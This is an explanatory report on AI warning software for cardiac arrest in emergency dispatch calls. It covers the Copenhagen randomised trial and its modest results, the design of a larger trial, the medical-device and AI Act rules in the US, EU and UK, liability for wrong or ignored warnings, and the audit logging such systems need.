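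Comparing recognition before and after launch would not isolate the effect of the alerts, because a launch also brings training and talk about cardiac arrest, which could improve recognition even with the software switched off. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the Copenhagen investigators wanted to know whether any increase came from the alerts or from dispatchers' greater focus on arrests. A randomised trial can separate the two, because both groups of calls go to the same staff over the same months.

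Two reporting guidelines cover the later stages. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, is for small live evaluations. Researchers following it should describe the users and their training, how the software fits into their work, how often users agreed with it, what went wrong, and any changes to the system during the study. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. These cover the version of the software, how it handled poor or missing input, how its output contributed to decisions, and how researchers analysed its errors. A study can follow either guideline and still be poor, but a buyer can use both as lists of questions for a vendor.

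### How the Copenhagen trial worked

The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the software flagged a possible cardiac arrest in an eligible call, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. In the control group, the software recorded the time but did not display the alert. The trial therefore excluded calls without an alert.

Blomberg and colleagues randomised 5,242 of the 5,847 calls the software flagged, assigning 2,581 to a visible alert and 2,661 to a suppressed one. They then checked these calls against the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry and removed 4,283 false alerts, because there was no arrest for the dispatcher to recognise. They removed another 305 calls for other reasons, such as someone starting CPR before calling or the arrest happening in front of an ambulance crew. This left 654 arrests, 318 with a visible alert and 336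 with a suppressed one.

Removing calls after randomisation can bias a trial, but the risk is small here because an alert during the call can hardly change whether the patient was already in arrest. The trial also randomised the calls that produced false alerts, though the paper doesn't report a comparison of the two groups for those calls. Such a comparison would have shown whether seeing a false alert leads dispatchers to send unnecessary ambulances or stay on the line longer.

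All dispatchers took part and gave written consent. The alert was a conspicuous display on their main screen that didn't block their other work. They could ignore it, but if they accepted it, they were told to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. The paper mentions no intermediate step, such as asking the caller to count breaths before deciding.

The researchers call the trial double-masked. Dispatchers didn't know in advance which calls would show an alert, but they knew once one appeared. The people who judged the outcomes and analysed the data didn't know which group each call was in. Syfrah (2020), which reproduces the trial's registry entry, says that the people judging outcomes listened to the recordings and filled in a 21-item questionnaire. The alert appeared on a screen, so the recordings would seldom have revealed it.

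The main outcome was the share of confirmed arrests that dispatchers recognised. The secondary outcomes were the time to recognition, the share of calls in which the dispatcher began CPR instructions, and the time until those instructions began. The researchers registered the trial late, in August 2019 according to the paper, or on 27 December 2019, four days before enrolment ended, according to Syfrah. This makes it hard to rule out that they chose the outcomes after seeing the data, though that is less of a worry because the trial found no significant effect.

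### What happened in the two groups

The table gives the published results, with times converted to seconds. The ranges in the last column are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published counts and standard deviations.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert suppressed (336 arrests) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | +2.6 points (−1.6 to +6.8) |
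| Mean time to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds | +1 second (−15 to +16) |
| CPR instructions started | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | +2.9 points (−4.5 to +10.3) |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 151 seconds | 149 seconds | +2 seconds (−19 to +24) |

None of these differences is statistically significant (the paper gives P = 0.15 for recognition). One of the paper's tables prints 93.1 per cent as 93.7, which would fit a group of 316. The trial makes a gain of more than about seven points unlikely, but a gain of three or four points would fit the data well, so it doesn't show that the alerts had no effect.

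The times cover only calls in which the dispatcher recognised the arrest or gave instructions. An alert that helped a dispatcher recognise an otherwise missed arrest late in the call would therefore lengthen the alert group's average time.

Dispatchers more often recognised an arrest without starting CPR instructions (90 calls in one group and 96 in the other) than missed the arrest (22 and 32). Some of the missing instructions are understandable, because a few callers couldn't reach the patient and about a quarter of callers were health care workers, who may have needed no instructions. A warning about recognition won't help with these calls, so a service that wants more patients to get compressions should look at them as well.

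### Why the warnings changed so little

On live calls, the model recognised 85.0 per cent of 1,110 arrests and dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent. An alert can help only with arrests that the model flags, so the 7.5-point difference across all arrests in the calls it processed does not measure the possible gain. Among the flagged arrests in the trial, dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5 per cent, so alerts could have added only 9.5 points even if dispatchers had followed every one.

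The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, roughly the gap between the model and dispatchers on the 2014 recordings. With hindsight, this was larger than the maximum possible effect. There was already a hint of this in the recordings, where dispatchers had missed 117 (15 per cent) of the 772 arrests that the model flagged. To gain 10 points, they would have had to act on two out of three useful alerts.

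The trial was therefore too small to reliably detect any realistic effect. With 654 arrests, it had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 5.5 percentage points, which would have required preventing more than half of the misses. If the true gain was the 2.6 points observed, the chance of a significant result was less than one in four.

Late warnings are a weaker explanation. In the control group, the suppressed alert came an average of 22 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. That gap should have shrunk considerably if dispatchers had acted on visible alerts straight away, but it was still 20 seconds when they could see the alert. The averages may include many calls in which the dispatcher recognised the arrest before the software did, so the warning came too late to matter. Lateness probably doesn't explain the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite an alert,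 because arrest calls typically continued for several minutes after the alert.

Something must therefore have kept dispatchers from using some of the alerts. They may have distrusted them, since 82 per cent of the alerts they could see were false. The number of alerts is a less likely cause, because dispatchers across the whole centre saw only about five a day. Too little training is also a plausible cause, and Blomberg and colleagues write that they should have taught dispatchers more about the system. Clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya hardly responded to red alerts until coaching began, which supports this explanation, though the setting was very different.

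The instructions may have mattered too. Dispatchers who accepted an alert had to send a physician-staffed vehicle, even though most alerts were false. The paper estimates that if dispatchers in both groups had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but also sent the full response to 1,519 more calls without one, or 28 for each extra arrest. The number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have risen by only 2.7 per cent, because about two-thirds of the false alerts were for calls that had received the full response anyway, but dispatchers could not have known this during a call.

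The trial can't separate the effects of distrust, training and instructions, because every dispatcher had the same training, saw the same display and faced the same share of false alerts. A new trial could separate them by varying one at a time, for instance by giving half the dispatchers practice calls with true and false alerts. Month-by-month results would also help, because if false alerts wear down trust, dispatchers should respond less often to true alerts as the trial goes on.

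Finally, the control group may have improved because of the software. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, and a dispatcher who learned from an alert may later have recognised a similar arrest without one. Blomberg and colleagues list this as a limitation, which would make the alerts look less useful than they were. Dispatchers recognised a larger share of arrests overall than in the 2014 recordings (77.5 per cent compared with 72.5), but ordinary improvement over four years could explain that equally well.

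### Live tests since 2021

No second randomised trial of a cardiac arrest warning on live calls seems to have appeared by October 2026. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2024 and found 62 studies on how dispatchers recognise arrests. Only the Copenhagen trial was randomised, and no randomised trial had compared dispatch protocols. Researchers in other branches of medicine have run more randomised trials of AI. Lam, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, found 39 published up to July 2021, and AI-assisted care did better than usual care in 30 of them. Most of the 39 trials were small and took place at a single centre, and 16 were in gastroenterology, where the software often points out growths during a colonoscopy. The Copenhagen trial was the only one in emergency medicine.

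There seems to be no randomised trial of call-listening software for stroke. The Danish model by Wenstrup and colleagues and the Norwegian model by Iversen and colleagues, published in June 2026, have results only from recorded calls.

The closest new evidence from a dispatch centre is a Swedish trial of software that doesn't listen to calls. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied situations where several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button. In half the cases, the software then marked the patient with the highest risk score, which it calculated from the nurses' typed notes and answers to standard questions. Dispatchers conferred with the nurses before deciding and could choose a different patient.

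The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient with the worst vital signs, as measured later by the crew. Dispatchers were correct in 68.3 per cent of 660 cases with the software and 62.5 per cent of 585 cases without it. Choosing at random would have been correct in 55.7 per cent. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63, so the result only just reached significance. The researchers warn that merely changing the random seed used to fill in missing vital signs could determine whether the result is significant.

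This software changed decisions, whatever the size of the benefit. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest score in 80.9 per cent of cases when they could see the marking, compared with 54.0 per cent when they couldn't. Several things may explain the contrast with Copenhagen. The Swedish dispatchers asked for advice when they already had to choose, whereas Copenhagen's alert interrupted a conversation. Following the Swedish advice required no extra resources, since the ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway. There was also more room for improvement, because dispatchers on their own did only slightly better than chance.

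Spangler and colleagues also checked for two problems that people suspect in Copenhagen. They found no sign that dispatchers lost trust in the software over almost four years, or that decisions made without it improved as dispatchers learned from it. An indicator of the model's confidence made no difference to how often dispatchers followed its suggestions. They followed 81.7 per cent of high-confidence suggestions and 80.3 per cent of low-confidence ones, even though the high-confidence ones were right more often (78.5 per cent compared with 67.4 per cent).

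Staff seem to have worked around the randomisation. The researchers excluded 350 cases in which someone reran the comparison before sending an ambulance, and 200 of those had first been assigned to the group without advice. Dispatchers may have rerun it in the hope of seeing the marking. Copenhagen's design avoids this because a dispatcher can't make the software flag the same call twice.

No study of a speech-based warning seems to have measured survival as an outcome. The Copenhagen paper reports that hearts restarted in 31.8 per cent of patients with a visible alert and 28.9 per cent without, but it lists this among the patients' characteristics, and the difference could easily be chance. Spangler and colleagues counted deaths only as part of a combined score. Other emergency trials have planned to measure such outcomes. The *HeartRunner Trial, Statistical Analysis Plan* (2020) gives 30-day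 survival as the main outcome of a trial that sends volunteers to people in cardiac arrest. The *Statistical Analysis Plan CAM-VISION* (2023), for a trial of live video during emergency calls, includes neurological condition 90 days after an arrest.

### A trial large enough to find an effect

Suppose several dispatch centres want to repeat the Copenhagen trial with better training and an alert that prompts one specific check. The software again shows or withholds each alert at random. The main outcome is whether someone starts chest compressions within four minutes of the start of the call. Evaluators can judge this from the recording, and it matters more to the patient than whether the dispatcher used the words "cardiac arrest".

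Assume that, without alerts, callers start CPR within four minutes in 40 of every 100 flagged arrests. Running the system silently would provide the real figure. Dispatchers miss nine or ten of the 100, and if alerts help them recognise half of those, they would recognise about five more. In Copenhagen, about two-thirds of recognised arrests led to CPR instructions. At that rate, about three of the five callers would receive instructions, and perhaps two would start CPR in time. Alerts could also speed up recognition in the other calls, and saving ten seconds might bring another two callers under the four-minute limit. An increase from 40 to 44 per cent is therefore plausible.

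For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of arrests needed in each group is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the proportion without the alert and p₂ is the proportion with it. If these are 0.40 and 0.44, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4864 ÷ 0.0016, or about 2,400 arrests per group and 4,800 in total. The table compares this with other possible outcomes.

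| Outcome | Without alert | With alert | Flagged arrests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, if alerts prevent half of the misses | 90.5% | 95.2% | 920 |
| Recognition, if the effect is the one seen in Copenhagen | 90.5% | 93.1% | 3,500 |
| Compressions within four minutes | 40% | 44% | 4,800 |
| Survival to 30 days | 12% | 12.4% | 210,000 |

The survival row assumes that survival is ten percentage points higher when compressions start within four minutes, so four more early starts per 100 arrests would save 0.4 lives. A trial large enough to detect that difference would take 35 years even if it enrolled every out-of-hospital arrest in Sweden, so survival can't be the main outcome. The centres should still record it so that researchers can later combine several trials and check that the alerts do no serious harm.

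Copenhagen had 654 usable arrests in 16 months, about 490 a year. One centre of that size would need almost ten years to reach 4,800, and ten would need about one year. The trial would need fewer arrests in a service where dispatchers miss more of them. *Swedish dispatchers’ compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* reports that dispatchers recognised 79 per cent of 936 arrests. If the rate were the same among flagged arrests, preventing half of the misses would raise it to 89.5 per cent, and about 370 arrests would be enough to detect the improvement. The rate among flagged arrests is probably higher, as it was in Copenhagen, so silent running has to come first to measure it.

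A service with that many misses should also improve its questions before it buys software. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which recognition rose from 72 to 81 per cent after dispatchers began asking callers who were unsure to count breaths aloud and hold the phone to the patient's mouth. Dispatchers in both groups of the new trial should use the best questions available. Otherwise, evaluators may credit the alert with an improvement that a better script would have produced.

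Randomising each alert would miss any harm in arrests that the software doesn't flag, because those arrests never enter the trial. Such harm could arise if dispatchers come to treat a screen without an alert as reassurance. The centres could detect it by randomising dispatchers instead of alerts and counting all their arrests. Calls handled by the same dispatcher tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. With 20 arrests per dispatcher and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the required sample rises by 38 per cent, from 4,800 to about 6,600. It would rise further because the unflagged arrests, which no alert can help, lower the average benefit.

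## What the law requires of a system that only advises

Warning software can still be regulated when a dispatcher makes the final decision. American law exempts some software that only advises professionals, but the exemption is meant for professionals who have time to examine the basis of the advice, and a dispatcher handling a cardiac arrest doesn't. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the software's purpose usually matters more than who makes the final decision.

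### The four American conditions

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software intended for diagnosis or treatment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. FDA (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions and gives dozens of examples. None involves an emergency call, so applying the conditions to a cardiac arrest warning takes some inference.

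The first condition is that the software must not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a system that measures the body for a medical purpose. It is uncertain whether software that first converts speech to text, like Copenhagen's, meets this condition. A supplier could argue that it does, because a telephone doesn't measure the body and a speech recogniser extracts only words that a person could have typed. But FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of coughs or recited sentences as a device. At a public briefing in March 2026, transcribed as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software analysing voice characteristics to advise on mental health would also be likely to fail. A model that listens for agonal gasps would probably fail for the same reason.

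The second condition is that the software must work with medical information of the kind that clinicians and patients discuss, such as symptoms. A caller's description of blue lips fits this well. However, FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources, such as textbooks or clinical guidelines, to support the information's relevance to the patient's care. A classifier trained on everything people say in a call will also use words that no textbook lists as symptoms, such as "ambulance" in the Danish stroke model.

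The third condition requires the software to support a health care professional with recommendations, without giving a specific diagnosis or directing the professional's judgement. The alert "Suspect cardiac arrest" names a single condition. FDA's closest example, which it considers a device, is software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional.

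The dispatcher may not count as a health care professional either. FDA uses the term for people licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to administer health care. Nurses and paramedics like those in Copenhagen would qualify, but call-takers without a clinical qualification, like those in Western Australia, probably would not. Dispatchers' training and certification vary across the United States, so the same software could meet this part of the test in one centre and fail it in another.

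The fourth condition is the hardest for a live warning to meet. The professional must be able to review the basis of the advice independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the advice itself. FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet this condition, because the user is unlikely to have enough time for that review. It applies this reasoning even to software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. However, the guidance sets no cut-off in minutes or hours. Officials said at the briefing that some 24-hour predictions could meet the condition, and that use in acute care does not decide the matter by itself. A cardiac arrest warning is clearly time-critical, because the dispatcher has to respond within seconds.

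Better explanations would probably not solve this problem. The FDA recommends that suppliers describe the software's purpose, inputs, development and testing. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient and any missing data. A centre could cover most of this in training, and the screen could quote "lips are blue" beside the warning, but the dispatcher would still have no time to judge how the model had weighed those words.

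A supplier might reply that the dispatcher doesn't rely primarily on the software, because he or she can check the warning by having the caller report each breath. This is reasonable, but that check tests whether the warning is correct, and the statute refers to reviewing "the basis" for the recommendation. FDA's guidance is not binding, and a court could interpret the statute differently.

FDA is concerned about automation bias, which it says increases when people must act urgently. Copenhagen's dispatchers showed little sign of it, but that wouldn't help a supplier much, since the exemption depends on what the software is intended to do rather than on whether users follow its advice.

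A live cardiac arrest warning is therefore probably a medical device in the United States. Its maker needs FDA's authorisation before selling it, unless an exemption or an enforcement policy covers that type of device. A dispatch centre should ask the supplier for the authorisation, or for a written explanation of why the product doesn't need one.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA published the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace the 2022 edition, and reissued it on 29 January after deleting a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The four conditions did not change, because only Congress can change them. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 edition argued that FDA had added limits with no basis in the statute. FDA made the revision without public consultation,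 which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

Software that gives a single answer still fails the third condition. The main change is that FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements for such software if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions. This can cover a single risk score, such as one that predicts future heart disease from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It doesn't cover an arrest warning, because that also fails the fourth condition.

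FDA also stopped considering urgency under the third condition and now considers it only under the fourth. An urgent tool needs to meet both, so the change doesn't help one that fails the fourth. Slower tools benefit more, and software like Penda's AI Consult would have a better chance of avoiding device rules in the United States, at least for advice that isn't urgent.

A prompt to transfer a caller to a nurse line is harder to classify. FDA is willing to leave unregulated software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but not software that recommends one for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment. Callers to 911 resemble the second group until someone has ruled out an emergency, so a prompt based on an analysis of the call is probably a device. The case for regulation is much weaker if the screen only displays the service's own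 transfer criteria for the dispatcher to apply.

Software that drafts notes may fall outside this test. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) lists electronic patient records and administrative support among the other kinds of software that Congress excluded. A plain record of the conversation probably falls under one of these exclusions, although they have conditions of their own. If the software adds a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, it is giving decision support and has to meet the four conditions.

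### American rules on discrimination and transparency

A product that avoids device regulation is still subject to other federal rules. Under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, health programmes that receive federal funding must not discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 rule by the Department of Health and Human Services applies this ban to the use of "patient care decision support tools", which include software and paper flowcharts. Since May 2025, covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination.

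A cardiac arrest model that uses only words has no input for national origin, so the duty to search for such inputs may not apply to it, but the general ban on discrimination still does. If the speech recogniser fails more often on foreign accents, some callers may get fewer correct warnings because of their national origin, and a service that knows this and does nothing would be in a weak legal position. It is less clear which dispatch centres the rule covers. It probably covers a fire department that bills Medicare for ambulance trips, but it may not cover a separate call centre run by the police. Other parts of the 2024 rule have been challenged in court, so a service should check the current text.

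The transparency rule, known as HTI-1, applies to federally certified health record systems. Mindbowser's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Regulations* (2026) points out that a product exempt from FDA's device rules can still fall under HTI-1 if it runs inside a certified record. Developers must show users information about the predictive tools they supply, including how they trained the tools and tested them for validity and fairness. In December 2025 the federal office responsible for the rule proposed removing much of this requirement. The rule is unlikely to affect dispatch software, which usually runs outside certified records.

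State and local laws can add further duties, such as those in Seattle's surveillance ordinance or in state laws on consent to recording.

### European device law and Rule 11

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting or monitoring disease. It has no general exemption for software that leaves the decision to a professional. Rule 11 places software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health (class IIb) or death or irreversible harm (class III). For class IIa and above, an independent assessor called a notified body must examine the product or its maker's quality system before the product goes on sale.

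European guidance puts software in a lower class when it has less influence on the decision. In a critical situation, software that makes the diagnosis belongs in class III, software that drives the next step in class IIb, and software that only informs the professional in class IIa. A literal reading of the rule would put a cardiac arrest warning in class III, since a wrong decision could cost a life. Under the guidance, the dispatcher's role can lower the class, but the software is still regulated.

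The alert "Suspect cardiac arrest" could fall into any of the three classes, depending on how the maker describes its purpose. Copenhagen's dispatchers were instructed to send a physician-staffed vehicle once they had accepted an alert, which makes the system look more like software that drives the next step. The classes could also change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Rule 11.

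### Why the AI Act covers emergency calls

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter duties for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Point 5(d) of its Annex III lists systems intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls", systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priority, and systems for triage of emergency patients. The wording doesn't require the system to act alone. A system that warns of cardiac arrest classifies a call in progress, and one that prompts nurses on a phone line helps set the call's priority, so both are probably high-risk.

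The Act allows a supplier to argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. Software that puts a transcript on the dispatcher's screen might qualify, but software that issues warnings meant to change what the dispatcher does next probably would not. The exception is unavailable for systems that profile people, and EU law defines profiling to include the automated evaluation of a person's health. Software that scores whether a particular patient is in cardiac arrest arguably does that. Suppliers who rely on the exception must document their reasons before selling the system and register it, although the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, simplifies the registration.

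AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is also high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess the device. A cardiac arrest warning system in class IIa or above would be high-risk even without point 5(d). The Omnibus clarifies that a supplier whose system is high-risk on both grounds should follow the assessment procedure in device law.

Foreign suppliers have these duties too, because the Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

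### Duties of suppliers and dispatch centres

The supplier of a high-risk system must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The supplier must identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, reduce them, and test whether the measures work. For a system that warns of cardiac arrest, the risks identified should include a server failure that looks like a low score, poor recognition of some accents, and dispatchers who take an empty screen to mean "no arrest".

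The system must also record events automatically, so that investigators can trace what it did. The supplier and the dispatch centre must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A useful log contains much more than the law requires.

In its instructions, the supplier must tell the centre how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. A careful supplier would also say which languages and kinds of calls the tests covered.

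The law requires human oversight. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The dispatch centre must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A centre that gave dispatchers an override button but disciplined them for using it would struggle to show that they had this authority.

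The centre, which the Act calls a deployer, must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. It has to inform its staff before introducing the system. It must also tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, which is difficult during a call about a cardiac arrest. A notice on the service's website might be enough, but this will remain uncertain until regulators address emergency calls. Public bodies must register their use of the system and assess its effect on fundamental rights before they start. The Omnibus lets them reuse relevant parts of any data protection assessment they have already written.

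The Act originally required suppliers and users of AI to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Under the Omnibus, they have to take measures to support it, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The duty to give oversight to competent people is separate, so a dispatch centre still can't leave a high-risk system to untrained dispatchers.

The Omnibus also extends to organisations that use high-risk AI, not just suppliers, the permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. This could help a centre check whether its software works less well for some ethnic groups. The organisation may use such data only if other data are inadequate for the purpose, and it must limit access and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The centre would also have to obtain the ethnicity data, which is difficult in emergency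 calls.

Data protection law also limits reliance on purely formal human control. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score could be such a decision if lenders relied heavily on it. If dispatchers followed nearly every prompt to transfer a caller, someone who was refused an ambulance could make a similar argument. No court seems to have applied the ruling to emergency calls.

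### When the European duties begin

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system that warns of cardiac arrest probably belongs to both groups. The Omnibus settles which assessment procedure applies to such a system, but the supplier would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

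Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Suppliers who follow official standards are presumed to comply with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports in an updated timeline that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that suppliers of medical devices can skip the matching duties in the AI Act.

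Systems already on the market may avoid these duties for longer. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explains that the duties apply to older systems only if someone significantly changes them, with a later deadline of 31 December 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The Act as passed in 2024 set that deadline at 2 August 2030. Copenhagen's arrest model, already in daily use, could therefore have until 2030. It isn't clear whether retraining a model on new calls or lowering its threshold would count as a significant change.

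Since 2 August 2026, organisations have had to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. This affects software that answers calls but not software that only the dispatcher sees. Organisations must also tell people when emotion recognition is used on them. That rule could cover a model that infers panic from a caller's voice, but it would not cover one that only looks for words such as "gasping".

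### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom. In Great Britain, software with a medical purpose is a device even if a professional makes the decision. The rules there still follow an older EU directive. Under those rules, makers have placed much advisory software in class I, the lowest class, and declared its compliance themselves. Software that allows direct diagnosis can belong in class IIa, which requires outside assessment. It is debatable whether warning a dispatcher of a suspected condition counts as direct diagnosis. The government plans to move more software into higher classes. Since June 2025, makers have also had stronger duties to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

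England has two clinical safety standards for health software, which apply in addition to device law. The first, DCB0129, requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, record how it has controlled them and present the evidence in a safety case. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training, oversees the work. The second, DCB0160, requires the organisation that introduces the software to do the same for its own setting. An ambulance service can't rely on the supplier's safety case alone, because the supplier doesn't know how many dispatchers are on duty at night or what they do when the server fails.

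Under NHS England's guidance, plain transcription software is unlikely to be a medical device, but software that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation probably is one. NHS England's national chief clinical information officer later ordered a halt to the use of unapproved note-drafting software, and suppliers rushed to certify their own products, according to a news summary in Citeline's *Expert*. Self-certification is normal for class I devices, so a clinic can learn little about the accuracy of the notes from the certificate alone.

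### Liability for wrong and ignored warnings

No court seems to have published a judgment on a dispatcher who followed or ignored an AI warning. Ordinary negligence and product liability law would apply, but the outcome is hard to predict because several people may have contributed to an error.

If a dispatcher follows a false cardiac arrest warning, the patient will rarely have much of a claim, since compressions do relatively little harm. Someone else might be harmed by a delay because the nearest ambulance was busy, but would have to link that delay to the warning. A mistaken transfer to a nurse line is more dangerous for everyone involved, because the harm falls on an identifiable caller and the records would show who recommended the transfer and who accepted it.

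A dispatcher who ignores a correct warning isn't automatically negligent. When most warnings are false, a competent dispatcher may have good reason to doubt one. A claim would be stronger if the centre required a specific check after every warning and the dispatcher skipped it. The employer is usually liable for its staff's negligence at work. It can also be at fault itself, for instance if it gave no training or ran the software on a server it knew was too small.

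The injured person must also show that the error caused the harm. Suppose that prompt CPR would have raised a patient's chance of survival from 5 to 15 per cent. In England, a claim for the death would normally fail because the patient would probably have died anyway. The House of Lords refused in 2005 to compensate a patient for a reduced chance of recovery. Washington State's Supreme Court, however, allowed a claim in 1983 over a late cancer diagnosis that had reportedly cut a patient's chance of survival from 39 to 25 per cent. The same ignored warning could therefore lead to compensation in Seattle but not in London, unless the patient's chances had been unusually good.

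Many American states shield 911 services from claims for ordinary negligence, though usually not for gross negligence. In England, however, the Court of Appeal held in 2000 that an ambulance service owed a duty of care to an asthmatic woman once it had accepted the call about her, and was liable for an unexplained delay.

Suppliers are likely to argue that a trained professional made the decision. American drug and device makers already use a version of this defence, under which they have to warn the clinician but not the patient. The defence is weaker if the supplier overstated the software's accuracy or concealed a known fault. It is also unclear whether a dispatcher without clinical training counts as the professional.

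EU law will soon make claims against suppliers easier. A new product liability directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people will have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the supplier was careless. Courts may presume that a defect existed, or that it caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A missed cardiac arrest does not prove a defect, because even a good model misses some. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI, so national law still governs most negligence claims. In the United Kingdom, lawyers disagree about whether software alone is a product under the 1987 act on defective products.

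A contract can divide the cost of a claim between the supplier and the dispatch centre, but it can't remove a patient's right to sue. The centre should at least settle who pays if the supplier changes the model without notice, the centre changes the threshold, or the software stops during a call.

The table summarises the rules that probably apply to three uses. Which rules apply depends on what the supplier claims the product does. "Uncertain" marks points on which regulators or courts could reasonably disagree.

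| | Cardiac arrest warning | Nurse-line prompt | Note drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Probably a device, because the decision is urgent | Probably a device if it analyses the call; uncertain if it only displays the service's criteria | Probably not a device unless it adds a diagnosis or advice |
| US discrimination rule | Applies if the service receives federal health funding; uncertain for separate call centres | Same as for the arrest warning | Uncertain whether drafting a note counts as decision support |
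| US transparency rule for health records | Probably does not apply to dispatch software | Probably does not apply to dispatch software | May apply inside a certified record; uncertain because of the proposed repeal |
| EU device law | Probably a device in class IIa or above; exact class uncertain | Probably a device; class uncertain | Probably not a device if it only records; uncertain if it summarises or interprets |
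| EU AI Act | Probably high-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 | Probably high-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 | Probably not high-risk unless it also classifies emergency calls or needs a notified body |
| UK device rules | Probably a device; class I or IIa uncertain | Probably a device; class uncertain | Transcription probably not a device; AI summaries probably are |
| Clinical safety standards in England | Apply | Apply | Apply |
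| Liability for errors | Uncertain; hard to prove that the error caused the death | Uncertain; easier to trace harm to the transfer | Clinician probably responsible for the note they approve; supplier's share uncertain |

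## Keeping records, auditing and monitoring after launch

When a dispatcher misses a cardiac arrest, the patient's family, a regulator or a court may want to know what the warning software did during the call. Investigators need records made at the time, because the supplier may since have changed the model or the service may have changed the alert threshold, and rerunning the recording could then give a different result.

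### What the log has to contain

An outsider who has never used the system should be able to reconstruct a call from these records:

| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Audio, with times | To hear what the caller and dispatcher said |
| The speech recogniser's text, with times | To find words it got wrong |
| Versions of the recogniser and classifier, and the threshold | To rerun the call on the same software |
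| The score for every second | To see how close the call came to a warning, and when |
| The time a warning appeared on the screen | To find delays between the score and the display |
| The dispatcher's keypresses, questions and dispatch code | To see how the dispatcher responded |
| The instructions in force that day | To judge whether the dispatcher followed them |
| The patient's final diagnosis | To know whether there was an arrest to recognise |
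| Periods when the software was down | To tell a low score from a missing one |

The dispatcher's own computer has to record the display time, because the server can only record when it sent the warning. The telephone system, the server and that computer also need synchronised clocks. A seven-minute call produces about 400 scores, which take up less storage than one second of audio.

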